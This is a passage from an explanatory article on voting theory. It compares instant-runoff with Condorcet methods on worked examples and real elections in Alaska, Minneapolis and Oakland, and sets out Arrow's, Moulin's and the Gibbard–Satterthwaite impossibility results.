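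The criterion itself adds little support for the method, because Hyman and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to instant-runoff voting, and it uses the instant-runoff order to decide who is major. The case for the method therefore depends on the association argument, which suits a primary better than a general election. The 34,049 people who voted Palin>Begich>Peltola were choosing their own representative, and it's hard to see why their preference between Begich and Peltola should count as interference. Hyman and colleagues also concede that the argument depends on political facts that ballots don't record, so it cannot justify using the method everywhere.

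Foley, an election-law scholar, and Maskin, who here argues for Condorcet methods, object that counting first choices this way eliminates the compromise candidate. In their example, 45% of voters rank Red>Purple>Blue, 25% Purple>Red>Blue and 30% Blue>Purple>Red. Head to head, Purple would beat Red by 55 to 45 and Blue by 70 to 30. But Purple has the fewest first choices, so it is eliminated and Red wins.

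Bristow-Johnson calls this the centre squeeze. Voters on both sides tend to rank a centrist second, but instant-runoff doesn't count those second choices while the voters' first choices are still in the race. Begich fits this description because most Palin and Peltola voters who ranked a second candidate chose him, while his own voters split between the other two.

The squeeze may also keep centrists from running, in which case it would never appear in election data. Foley and Maskin's example is the 2022 Senate race in Ohio, where the Republican senator, Rob Portman, did not seek re-election. They guess that as an independent Portman would have had 16% of first choices, yet would have beaten the Republican JD Vance by 54 to 46 and the Democrat Tim Ryan by 60 to 40 in head-to-head contests. Because these figures are guesses, the example shows how the squeeze could deter centrists but not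 how often it does.

*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) points out that in a three-candidate race, a Condorcet winner who loses under instant-runoff voting always has the fewest first-choice votes, because a Condorcet winner who reached the final round would win it. If a Condorcet method elected this centrist, the public might think that the candidate with the fewest votes had won. Foley and Maskin suggest a ballot on which voters choose directly between each pair of candidates, so there would be no first-choice totals to compare.

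## How do Condorcet methods work, and what if majorities form a cycle?

A Condorcet method elects the Condorcet winner, if there is one. Voters don't need to vote separately on each pair, because their rankings already show which candidate they prefer. With m candidates there are m(m − 1)/2 pairwise contests, or 45 for ten candidates.

In the 55-voter profile, every Condorcet method elects E, who beats each of the other four candidates. D beats A, B and C, C beats A and B, and B beats A, so the majority order is E>D>C>B>A, the exact reverse of the order by first-place votes.

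Each precinct can also publish its own table of pairwise totals, and adding those tables gives the result for the whole electorate. Instant-runoff voting doesn't allow this.

### How majorities form a cycle

Suppose three voters cast the ballots A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but a different pair of voters makes up each majority, so the majorities form a cycle. Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

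Whoever wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate. One of the losing candidates is also always a spoiler. If A wins, for example, B is a spoiler, because C would beat A if B weren't standing. The same is true of any three-way cycle under any rule that follows the majority when only two candidates stand.

The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed that cycles cannot arise if all voters place the candidates on the same line, such as left to right, and like candidates less the further they are from the voter's own favourite. With three candidates on a line, nobody ranks the middle one last. In the three-ballot cycle, each candidate comes last on one ballot, so none can be the middle one.

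A cycle may include only some of the candidates. For example, three candidates may beat each other in a circle while all of them beat a fourth. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members each beat everyone outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate is the set's only member.

### Six ways to choose a winner

Condorcet methods give different results only when there is no Condorcet winner. An example from Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, shows how far apart they can be. Twenty-one voters rank four candidates:

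| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | W | Y | Z | X |
| 2 | X | W | Z | Y |
| 4 | Y | Z | X | W |
| 4 | Z | X | W | Y |
| 3 | Z | Y | X | W |

Every candidate loses at least one of the six contests:

| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Z beats X | 19–2 | 17 |
| Y beats X | 15–6 | 9 |
| W beats Y | 14–7 | 7 |
| X beats W | 13–8 | 5 |
| Y beats Z | 12–9 | 3 |
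| Z beats W | 11–10 | 1 |

Copeland's method elects the candidate with the most pairwise wins. Y and Z tie with two each, while W and X have one each. Arthur Copeland proposed the method in 1951. The usual modern version differs from Llull's thirteenth-century rule only in giving each candidate half a point for a tied contest instead of a full point. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, allows a tied contest to be worth any value from zero to one.

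Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. W's worst defeat is by 5 votes, X's by 17, Y's by 7 and Z's by 3, so Z wins. This means Z needs the fewest extra supporters to become the Condorcet winner. Four more voters who ranked Z first would be enough. The weakness of minimax is that it ignores everything except each candidate's worst defeat. *Split Cycle* gives an example in which three candidates beat each other in a cycle by sizeable margins and all narrowly beat a fourth, and minimax elects the fourth even though that candidate lost every contest.

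Ranked pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, takes the contests in order from largest margin to smallest and accepts each result unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts Z over X, Y over X and W over Y. It rejects X over W, because W is already above Y and Y above X. It then accepts Y over Z and rejects Z over W, because W is above Y and Y above Z. The final order is W>Y>Z>X, so W wins. The method overrules a majority only when a chain of majorities, each at least as large, ranks the two candidates in the opposite order.

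The Schulze method, which Markus Schulze proposed in 1997, also uses chains. A path from one candidate to another is a chain of pairwise wins, and its strength is the margin of its narrowest win. For each pair of candidates, the method compares the strongest path in each direction. Z beats W directly by only 1 vote, but the path from Z through X to W has strength 5. The only path from W to Z goes through Y and has strength 3, so Z finishes ahead of W. Only Y beats Z, by 3 votes, so no path to Z is stronger than 3. Z's strongest paths to the others have strengths of 17 and 5, so Z also finishes ahead of X and Y and wins the election.

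The Kemeny-Young method considers every possible order of the candidates and picks the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes. The order W>Y>Z>X agrees with 14 voters on W over Y, 10 on W over Z, 8 on W over X, 12 on Y over Z, 15 on Y over X and 19 on Z over X, for a total of 78 votes. The runner-up, Y>Z>X>W, has 77, so W wins. A Condorcet winner always comes first in the best order, because moving that candidate up past any rival gains more votes than it loses. The method can be justified statistically as an estimate of a correct order.

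Black's method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. The Borda scores are Z 39, Y 34, W 32 and X 21, so Z wins. Black's method is easy to explain, but in a cycle it has the Borda count's problem with clones, and it may elect someone outside the Smith set.

| Method | Elects | Winner here | Work once the pairwise table is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Candidate with the most wins | Y and Z tie | Count the wins in each row |
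| Minimax | Candidate with the smallest worst defeat | Z | Find each candidate's worst defeat |
| Ranked pairs | Top of the order built from the largest margins | W | Sort the contests and check each for a cycle |
| Schulze | Candidate with the stronger path against every rival | Z | About m³ steps |
| Kemeny-Young | Top of the order that agrees with the most votes | W | NP-hard |
| Black | Borda winner, if there is a cycle | Z | Add up each row |

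A computer can run most of these methods in a fraction of a second, even with hundreds of candidates. The Kemeny-Young method is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case without the work growing explosively as candidates are added. Ten candidates have about 3.6 million possible orders, and 20 have more than two quintillion. Some algorithms avoid checking every order, so this rarely matters in an ordinary election, but it can when ranking many items.

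Ranked pairs is quick to compute if officials decide in advance how to order equal margins. Finding every candidate who could win under some order is much harder, which limited the tests of ranked pairs in the simulations for *Split Cycle* to six or seven candidates.

Of the six methods, only ranked pairs and Schulze resist clones, which is a good reason to prefer them if parties can nominate as many candidates as they like. In practice, the choice between minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze rarely matters. Schulze cites random simulations in which his method and minimax agreed in almost 99% of cases. When a cycle has three members, ranked pairs and Schulze both ignore the narrowest of the three wins, and minimax does the same unless it elects someone outside the cycle. The methods differ in the 21-voter example because all four candidates are in the cycle.

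The Schulze method is the most widely used Condorcet method. The Debian software project adopted it in 2003 by 144 votes to 16, and the Wikimedia Foundation used it for three board elections. By Schulze's count, more than 200 organisations with a total of over four million members were using it in October 2026. Few governments have tried it, though the Spanish city of Silla adopted it for referendums in 2016.

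### Minneapolis, 2021

In November 2021, five candidates ran for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council. Two were weak and dropped out early in the instant-runoff count. The other three were Cam Gordon, the Green incumbent, Yusra Arab, a Democrat, and Robin Worlobah, a democratic socialist. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, give the ballots with only these three left:

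| First choice | Gordon second | Arab second | Worlobah second | Nobody second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon | – | 801 | 1,177 | 822 | 2,800 |
| Arab | 908 | – | 756 | 1,572 | 3,236 |
| Worlobah | 1,299 | 1,088 | – | 492 | 2,879 |

Each candidate's votes against a rival are their own first places plus the ballots of the third candidate's supporters who ranked them second:

| Contest | Winner's votes | Loser's votes | Margin |
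|---|---|---|---|
| Arab beats Gordon | 3,236 + 1,088 = 4,324 | 2,800 + 1,299 = 4,099 | 225 |
| Gordon beats Worlobah | 2,800 + 908 = 3,708 | 2,879 + 756 = 3,635 | 73 |
| Worlobah beats Arab | 2,879 + 1,177 = 4,056 | 3,236 + 801 = 4,037 | 19 |

(McCune and McCune's text gives Gordon 4,098 votes against Arab, but their table adds up to 4,099.) This is a cycle. The voters did not see the three candidates as points on one line, since for each candidate, more than 1,700 voters ranked that candidate below the other two.

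Instant-runoff voting eliminated Gordon, who had the fewest first places, and Worlobah then beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. Arab would have won if 80 of the voters who ranked Arab>Gordon>Worlobah had put Gordon first, because Worlobah would then have been eliminated by one vote. Arab would also have won both parts of the ward if they had been counted separately, beating Gordon by 944 to 939 in precincts 1 and 5 and Worlobah by 3,153 to 3,141 in the other nine precincts.

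The Condorcet methods mostly choose Arab if they measure each win by its margin:

- Copeland's method gives a three-way tie, because each candidate wins once.
- Minimax elects Arab, whose only defeat is by 19 votes. Worlobah's is by 73 and Gordon's by 225.
- Ranked pairs accepts Arab over Gordon and then Gordon over Worlobah. It rejects Worlobah over Arab, which would complete the cycle, and elects Arab.
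- The Schulze method finds a path from Arab through Gordon to Worlobah with strength 73, against 19 for Worlobah's direct win over Arab. Arab's direct win over Gordon has strength 225, against 19 for the path back through Worlobah. Arab wins.
- The Kemeny-Young method prefers Arab>Gordon>Worlobah, with 12,069 votes in agreement, to Worlobah>Arab>Gordon, with 12,015.
- Black's method elects Arab, with Borda scores of 8,361 for Arab, 7,807 for Gordon and 7,691 for Worlobah if unranked candidates get no points.

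These results depend on how the strength of a win is measured, because many ballots don't rank all three candidates. Schulze discusses alternatives to margins, including "winning votes", which compares wins by the winner's votes and uses the loser's votes only to break ties. The two measures put the contests in the same order if every voter ranks every candidate, but they don't in Minneapolis. The 1,572 voters who ranked only Arab took no side between Gordon and Worlobah, so Gordon won that contest with just 3,708 votes, the lowest winning total of the three. That makes it the weakest win by winning votes, so minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all disregard it and elect Worlobah.

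This probably explains a puzzling result in *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026), which lists Worlobah as the winner under all three methods. The paper's printed margins, from the ballots with all five candidates, are 225, 73 and 15, which would make Arab the winner. Black's method has a similar problem. If each unranked candidate gets one point, one of the three options that McCune and Wilson describe, Worlobah has the highest Borda score. Worlobah also had the most first places before the two weak candidates dropped out. Both candidates have a reasonable claim to the seat, and a city using a Condorcet method would have to choose the measure before the election.

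The cycle might have disappeared if voters could have ranked all five candidates, as McCune (2023) points out in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*. Minneapolis lets them rank only three. In the table, 822 ballots for Gordon rank neither Arab nor Worlobah. If 20 of those voters had also ranked Arab above Worlobah, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner.

Oakland's 2022 school board election is a cleaner example of a cycle, because voters could rank all three official candidates. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322. Manigo's win is the weakest by both margin and winning votes, so minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze all elect Hutchinson. Instant-runoff voting elects him too, but Resnick took office first because the counting software had mishandled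 235 ballots that began with a blank or a write-in candidate. Resnick later resigned, and Hutchinson replaced him in March 2023.

### Two recent proposals

Split Cycle looks at each cycle separately and marks its narrowest win. It then discards all the marked wins and elects whoever has no defeats left. The 21-voter example has three cycles:

| Cycle | Margins | Discarded win |
|---|---|---|
| W beats Y, Y beats X, X beats W | 7, 9, 5 | X over W |
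| W beats Y, Y beats Z, Z beats W | 7, 3, 1 | Z over W |
| W beats Y, Y beats Z, Z beats X, X beats W | 7, 3, 17, 5 | Y over Z |

The wins that remain are Z over X, Y over X and W over Y, so W and Z are both undefeated. W wins under ranked pairs and Z wins under Schulze. *Split Cycle* proves that the method's winners always include those of ranked pairs and Schulze, so it can produce more ties than either. But under Split Cycle a candidate can lose only to someone who beat them directly, whereas Schulze can rule out a candidate because of a chain through others. Split Cycle also guarantees that a winning candidate still wins, or at least ties, when more voters who rank that candidate first turn up, which ranked pairs and Schulze don't. Whether the extra ties are worth it depends on the tiebreaker. A second round between the tied candidates seems acceptable, but many people would object to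 drawing lots for a seat in parliament.

BallotRank adapts PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. Each candidate starts with an equal share of the total weight and repeatedly passes some of it to the candidates who beat them, in proportion to the margins, while keeping a part that depends on their own wins. The final shares rank all the candidates. In Minneapolis the winner is Arab. Todd and Volić compared BallotRank with minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze on 16 real elections without a Condorcet winner. Apart from two ties, the three older methods always agreed with each other, but BallotRank agreed with them only six times. Todd and Volić regard this as an advantage because BallotRank uses more of the information in the pairwise table. But BallotRank has a serious drawback in that it is neither monotonic nor resistant to clones, whereas ranked pairs and Schulze are both.

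### Objections and replies

The main principle of Condorcet methods is easy to explain, despite the common objection that the methods are not. Anyone who has followed a sports league will understand that a team that beats all the others should finish first. The rules for cycles are harder to explain, and the law must cover them even though public elections seldom produce a cycle. For a cycle of three, the rule can be as short as "ignore the narrowest win". Better Choices for Democracy, an American campaign group, proposes electing the candidate with the most pairwise wins and, if several tie, the one with the smallest loss. That rule would have elected Arab in Minneapolis. Cycles of four or more are harder to explain under ranked pairs or Schulze, and voters would probably have to trust the officials or a computer.

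Ties are a bigger problem for small groups. In the three-ballot cycle, every win has the same margin, so all six methods tie. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in only 73.6% of 22,309 online polls, and the polls that had one averaged 33 ballots. Other rules also produce ties when few people vote, so ties are a reason for a committee to agree on a tie-break in advance rather than to reject Condorcet methods. Under Copeland's method, though, ties don't become rare as the electorate grows, and the Minneapolis election would have ended in a three-way tie even with nearly 9,000 ballots.

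The remaining objection, which also applies to centrists like Begich, is that the winner may be the first choice of very few voters, or even none. Suppose three equal camps each rank their own leader first and a fourth candidate, M, second. M beats each leader by two to one without being anyone's first choice, and many voters would find it strange if M took office.

Supporters of Condorcet methods reply that first-choice totals depend heavily on who else is running. E has only 6 first places in the 55-voter profile but would get 28 to 37 votes against any single rival. If any of the three leaders had been elected instead of M, two-thirds of the voters would have preferred M. The reply is strong if the aim is to avoid a winner whom a majority would replace with one particular rival, but weaker if voters think a winner needs enthusiastic supporters, because ranked ballots don't record how much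 anyone likes M.

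## Why does no ranked rule pass every test of fairness?

Clones can swing a Borda count, an instant-runoff candidate can lose by gaining votes, and the Condorcet methods disagree with one another when majorities form a cycle. To compare rules, theorists turn complaints like these into tests. A rule passes a test only if no possible profile makes it fail, so one bad example is enough, however contrived. Seven tests come up most often:

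- Majority: a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first wins.
- Condorcet: the Condorcet winner, if there is one, wins.
- Monotonicity: raising the winner on some ballots, with no other change, never makes that candidate lose.
- Participation: no voter gets a better result by staying at home.
- Reinforcement: if two electorates choose the same winner, that candidate still wins when officials merge the ballots.
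- Clone independence: adding or removing a clone never moves the win into or out of the group of clones, or from one outsider to another.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order in which two candidates finish depends only on how each voter orders those two.

| | Majority | Condorcet | Monotonicity | Participation | Reinforcement | Clones | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
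| Plurality | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Borda | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Instant-runoff | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Minimax | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Schulze | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Kemeny-Young | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

*Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (Felsenthal, 2010) covers five of these rules and gives the same results for them on every test except clone independence, which it omits.

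Minimax can fail with clones when the clones beat each other in a cycle. Suppose nine voters all rank the clones A, B and C next to each other, with five voters placing them above D and four placing them below. Three of the nine order the clones A>B>C, three B>C>A and three C>A>B. Each clone loses to another by 6 to 3, while D loses to each clone by only 5 to 4, so minimax elects D. If B and C had not run, A would have beaten D.

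Under Kemeny-Young, clones can hurt their own side. In the 23-voter cycle from the discussion of Nanson's method, X beats Y by 13 votes, Y beats Z by 7 and Z beats X by 3. Kemeny-Young overrules Z's narrow win and elects X. If X's party adds two clones, Z beats all three of the party's candidates by 3 votes each, for a total of 9. Overruling Y's 7-vote win over Z is now the smaller change, so Z is elected.

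Ranked pairs and Schulze have identical rows, but *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) separates them with a stricter test, meant to capture whether a rule's resistance to clones is easy to see. Instant-runoff and ranked pairs pass because they count votes in natural rounds, while Schulze fails because it compares paths without such rounds.

### Arrow's theorem

Every rule in the table fails independence, as a cycle of three ballots shows. If every voter ranks C last, all seven rules put A above B exactly when a majority does. Under independence, the order of A and B would depend only on how voters order those two, so moving C on the ballots could not change it. Each rule would then have to follow the majority on A and B for every set of ballots, and likewise on the other pairs. But with the ballots A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no ranking can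 follow all three.

That leaves rules that don't follow the majority on each pair. Kenneth Arrow dealt with those in 1951. His theorem covers any procedure that turns the rankings of a finite number of voters into one collective ranking of three or more candidates. Both kinds of ranking may contain ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure gives a result for every possible profile.
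- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto, or unanimity: if every voter ranks one candidate above another, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as defined above.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose every strict preference appears in the result whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five.

With three voters, the conditions leave so few procedures that it's possible to check them all, as D’Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet’s paradox to Arrow*, does. There are more than 10¹⁶⁸ ways to assign a collective ranking to each profile of three voters and three candidates, if nobody's ranking has ties. Independence and unanimity together force the procedure to treat every pair of candidates the same way, and then the only thing left to settle is whether each voter prevails when the other two disagree.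 That gives eight possibilities:

- If no voter prevails alone, the rule is majority rule, which the cycle defeats.
- If every voter prevails alone, the minority always wins, and the same three ballots produce a cycle in the other direction.
- If exactly one voter prevails alone, that voter is a dictator. This accounts for three of the eight.
- If exactly two voters prevail alone, the result goes against the remaining voter unless all three agree. This accounts for the last three. Suppose that voter ranks A>B>C and the others rank B>A>C and A>C>B. The result has B above A and C above B, but everyone agrees that A is above C, so there is a cycle.

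Only the three dictatorships always produce a ranking.

For any number of voters, Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, finds the dictator directly. The first of his proofs has four steps:

1. If every voter puts B either first or last, the collective ranking must do so too. Suppose instead that it has A level with or above B, and B level with or above C. Let every voter move C above A. Because B is at one end of every ballot, nobody has to change their order of A and B or of B and C. By independence, A therefore stays level with or above B, and B level with or above C, which puts A level with or above C. But every voter now prefers C to A, so this breaks unanimity.
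2. Start with B last on every ballot, so that B finishes last. Let the voters move B to the top one at a time. B finishes first at the end and, by step 1, never finishes in between, so there is one voter, V, whose move takes B from last to first.
3. V decides between A and C. Let V rank A>B>C, while those who moved before V keep B first and those after V keep B last. Everyone except V may order A and C as they like. All voters order A and B as they did just before V's move, when B finished last, so A finishes above B. They order B and C as they did just after it, when B finished first, so B finishes above C. A therefore finishes above C, even if V is the only voter who wants that. The same holds for any pair that doesn't include B.
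4. Repeating the argument with C in B's place shows that some voter decides between A and B. V's move in step 2 changed the order of A and B, so that voter must be V, who therefore decides every pair.

Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, checked this proof by computer and derived from it the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns manipulation.

### Why a Condorcet method can punish voters for turning up

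Plurality and the Borda count pass the participation test because an extra ballot never gives a candidate more points than it gives to a candidate ranked higher. The French economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four candidates and 25 voters, every Condorcet method fails the test, sometimes giving a voter a worse result than if they had abstained.

The proof depends on the fact that a Condorcet method that passes participation can never elect X when another candidate, Y, beats X by a wider margin than anyone beats Y. If X did win, new voters could arrive who all rank X first and Y second. Each would cut Y's lead over X by one vote and improve Y's margin against everyone else by one. With the right number of new voters, Y would beat every other candidate, including X, so the method would have to elect Y. By voting, the newcomers would have replaced their first choice with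 their second, which violates participation.

Now take 15 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | D | B | C |
| 3 | A | D | C | B |
| 5 | D | B | C | A |
| 4 | B | C | A | D |

Then let four more voters join, all ranking C>A>B>D:

| Contest | Margin with 15 voters | Margin with 19 voters |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B by 3 | A by 1 |
| A and C | C by 3 | C by 7 |
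| A and D | A by 5 | A by 9 |
| B and C | B by 9 | B by 5 |
| B and D | D by 7 | D by 3 |
| C and D | D by 7 | D by 3 |

With 15 voters, D cannot win, because A beats D by 5 votes and no other candidate beats A by more than 3. B and C cannot win either, because D beats both by 7 and loses only to A, by 5. A must therefore win.

With 19 voters, A cannot win, because C beats A by 7 votes and loses to nobody by more than 5. C cannot win either, because B beats C by 5 and loses to nobody by more than 3. The winner must therefore be B or D. The four newcomers prefer A to both, and A would have won if they had not voted, so voting gave them a worse result. Ruling out A requires adding six more voters and ruling out C requires adding four, so the proof never needs more than 25.

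In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) lowered this number to 12 voters, using a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. For four candidates, 12 is the exact limit, because the program also constructed a Condorcet method that passes participation with up to 11 voters. That method agrees with minimax in 99.8% of cases. A committee of 11 could therefore avoid the problem, but only with an unfamiliar rule. Minimax can fail with seven voters, however it breaks ties, and Kemeny-Young can fail with four.

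Under the Kemeny-Young method, a voter can get a better result by not voting. Suppose the first of four voters ranks A>B>C>D, and each later voter casts the previous voter's ballot with its top candidate moved to the bottom, so the second ranks B>C>D>A. All four candidates then tie. If the tie-break elects D, the voter who ranked D last could have stayed home, and C, whom that voter prefers to D, would have won. Whichever candidate wins the tie-break, the voter who ranked that candidate last has the same reason to stay home.

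The theorem applies only with four or more candidates. Moulin showed that with three, minimax with a fixed tie-break passes the participation test. *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* (2014) proves that with four or more candidates, if voters may rank candidates equal, any Condorcet method can make a candidate lose because of a ballot that ranks them first, alone or level with others, and can make a candidate win because of a ballot that ranks them last. Minimax avoids both paradoxes if every ballot is a strict ranking.

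### Why merging electorates leads to points

Under Young's theorem, mentioned earlier for the Borda count, a rule that treats all voters and all candidates alike can satisfy reinforcement only if it awards points by position. Write a profile as a list of numbers, one for each possible ranking, so that merging two electorates adds their lists. If A wins on two lists, reinforcement makes A win on their sum, and so on any mixture of the two. The lists on which A wins therefore form a region without dents, as do the lists on which B wins. Two such regions that don't overlap can be separated by a flat boundary, which corresponds to a weighted sum where each ballot adds a fixed number of points for A or for B. Because the rule treats all voters and all candidates alike, those points can depend only on the places that A and B hold. The rule may use further sets of points to break ties.

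Rules that award points by position can fail the Condorcet test. Endriss (2021), in *Voting Rules and Characterisation Results*, gives an example with seven voters, whose ballots could be three A>B>C, two B>C>A, one B>A>C and one C>A>B. A beats each rival 4 to 3 head to head, so the Condorcet test requires A to win. A and B each have three first places, but B has three second places to A's two, so B wins whenever second place is worth more than third. Under plurality, which gives no points for second or third place, A and B tie.

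It follows that no Condorcet method passes reinforcement. The next example shows this for four of them at once:

| | 16 voters | 22 voters | All 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 7 A>B>C, 6 B>C>A, 3 C>A>B | 8 A>C>B, 7 B>A>C, 7 C>B>A | |
| A and B | A 10–6 | B 14–8 | B 20–18 |
| A and C | C 9–7 | A 15–7 | A 22–16 |
| B and C | B 13–3 | C 15–7 | B 20–18 |
| Kemeny-Young order | A>B>C | A>C>B | B>A>C |

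Each of the two electorates has a cycle. Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny-Young all disregard the narrowest win and elect A in both. When officials merge the ballots, the cycle disappears and B wins.

Kemeny-Young can still pass a version of the test that compares whole rankings instead of winners. When two electorates merge, the number of votes that agree with each order is the sum of the numbers from the two electorates, so an order with the highest total in both also has the highest total in the merged electorate. In the example, the two electorates put A first but choose different orders, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no other Condorcet method has this property. It's useful to a panel that publishes a full ranking, but in an election for one seat, a candidate can still win both halves of a city and lose.

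### What the theorems leave open

Arrow's theorem shows that each ranked rule breaks at least one of its conditions for at least one set of ballots. Some rules can still be much better than others, and failures may be rare. The theorem therefore doesn't support the political scientist William Riker's 1982 argument that it makes government by the will of the people an incoherent idea.

In the table, ranked pairs and Schulze pass every test that minimax passes, and clone independence as well. Minimax's only advantage here is that it does better on participation. The number of tests a rule passes is a poor guide to its quality, though. Plurality passes four, as many as ranked pairs and Schulze, but it can elect a candidate whom most voters rank last, a flaw the table doesn't cover.

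Felsenthal makes the same point about his own count of 14 paradoxes. Plurality and Borda are vulnerable to six each, the fewest of the 17 procedures he compares, but some paradoxes are special cases of others and some are much more serious. He would disqualify any rule that can break monotonicity, reject a candidate whom a majority ranks first, elect one whom a majority ranks last, or elect one whom every voter ranks below the same rival. That eliminates plurality, Borda, instant-runoff and minimax. He prefers Kemeny-Young. Ranked pairs and Schulze, which he does not assess, also avoid all four faults.

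Felsenthal would disqualify a rule for these faults however unlikely they are, which seems too strict. In the elections that Fox and Bruyns checked, the Borda count almost never rejected a majority's first choice. Its weakness with clones is a better reason to disqualify it.

He has a better case for being more tolerant of faults that appear only when there is a cycle, such as Moulin's paradox. Suppose X is the Condorcet winner without a group of like-minded voters, and Y is the Condorcet winner with them. Their votes must have turned the contest between X and Y in Y's favour, so they prefer Y and gain by voting. A Condorcet method can therefore leave them worse off for voting only if there is no Condorcet winner in at least one of the two cases, and public elections seldom produce a cycle. Instant-runoff can fail without a cycle. It failed monotonicity in Alaska even though Begich was the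 Condorcet winner.

The independence condition is also open to question. The political theorist Gerry Mackie, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thinks the word "irrelevant" is misleading. The condition rightly excludes voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln from the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore in 2000, but it also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Maskin gives a similar reason for weakening the condition when he defends the Borda count.

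### When preferences fall along a line

Arrow's theorem assumes that voters could rank the candidates in any order. If their rankings are limited in certain ways, some rules can meet the other four conditions. The best-known case is Duncan Black's single-peaked preferences, in which all voters place the candidates on the same line and each voter likes candidates less the farther they are, in either direction, from that voter's favorite.

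With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majority rule on each pair of candidates always produces a ranking. The top candidate is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites. The median voter and everyone further right prefer this candidate to any candidate further left, and together they are a majority. Likewise, the median voter and everyone further left are a majority who prefer this candidate to any candidate further right.

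With an even number of voters, ties can still make the group's ranking inconsistent. If one voter ranks C>A>B and the other B>C>A, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. Moulin avoids this by adding a fixed "phantom" ballot to make the number of ballots odd.

Dasgupta and Maskin give a more general result, which doesn't require the candidates to be arranged along a line. If the set of possible preferences never produces a majority cycle, an extension of majority rule satisfies independence and unanimity, treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, and gives nobody a reason to vote insincerely.

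Real voters vary in how well they fit a line. In the Alaska special election, only 6% of those who ranked at least two of the three candidates put Begich last, so nearly all of them fit a line with Begich in the middle. The Minneapolis voters did not fit any line. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites evidence that discussion before a vote sometimes brings preferences closer to a single line, though a group can't count on it. Even when voters do fit a line, this helps only the rules that follow majorities. Instant-runoff still eliminated Begich in Alaska.

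### Asking voters for more than a ranking

Voters can also grade each candidate, for example from excellent to terrible. One rule ranks candidates by their median grade, the middle grade when a candidate's grades are listed in order. With an odd number of voters, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. It satisfies independence because a candidate's median depends only on that candidate's own grades. Late in life, Arrow accepted that his framework had left out grades, and he said in a 2012 interview that grading "changes the nature of voting".

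Grading escapes Arrow's theorem only if voters mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If one voter's "good" may be another's "acceptable", the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of the theorem applies. Numerical scores have the same problem. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid the impossibility unless the strengths are comparable between people.

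Voters may also grade candidates relative to one another, giving their favourite the top grade and the worst candidate the bottom one. A candidate who joins or leaves the race can then change the others' grades, so spoilers are possible again.

Grading rules also fail tests that many ranked rules pass. Majority judgment, a refined version of median grading, can reject a candidate whom a majority ranks first and elect one whom a majority ranks last. It is vulnerable to ten of the 14 paradoxes on Felsenthal's list, more than any other procedure he reviews.

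## Which rules are easiest to manipulate?

The tests in the previous section treat every ballot as sincere, but voters can sometimes get a better result by misstating their preferences. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner without using chance, let voters rank the candidates in any order, and give at least three candidates some way to win. Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or there is some set of ballots where a voter can get a better result by voting insincerely.

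The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows from Arrow's. Suppose that nobody can gain by lying. If one voter changes their ballot and the winner changes from A to B, the old ballot must rank A above B and the new one B above A. Otherwise, a voter who sincerely held one of those rankings would gain by casting the other. We can compare any two candidates by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping their order, and seeing which wins. The result can depend only on how each voter orders those two, which is Arrow's independence condition. These comparisons also form a ranking and respect unanimity, so by Arrow's theorem there is a dictator.

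Electing the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot would give voters no reason to lie, but few electorates would accept that rule. The usual rules can be compared by how voters can manipulate them and how often manipulation would work. Most research on how often it would work looks at coalitional manipulation, in which a group of voters obtains a winner they all prefer by casting insincere ballots.

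### Compromising

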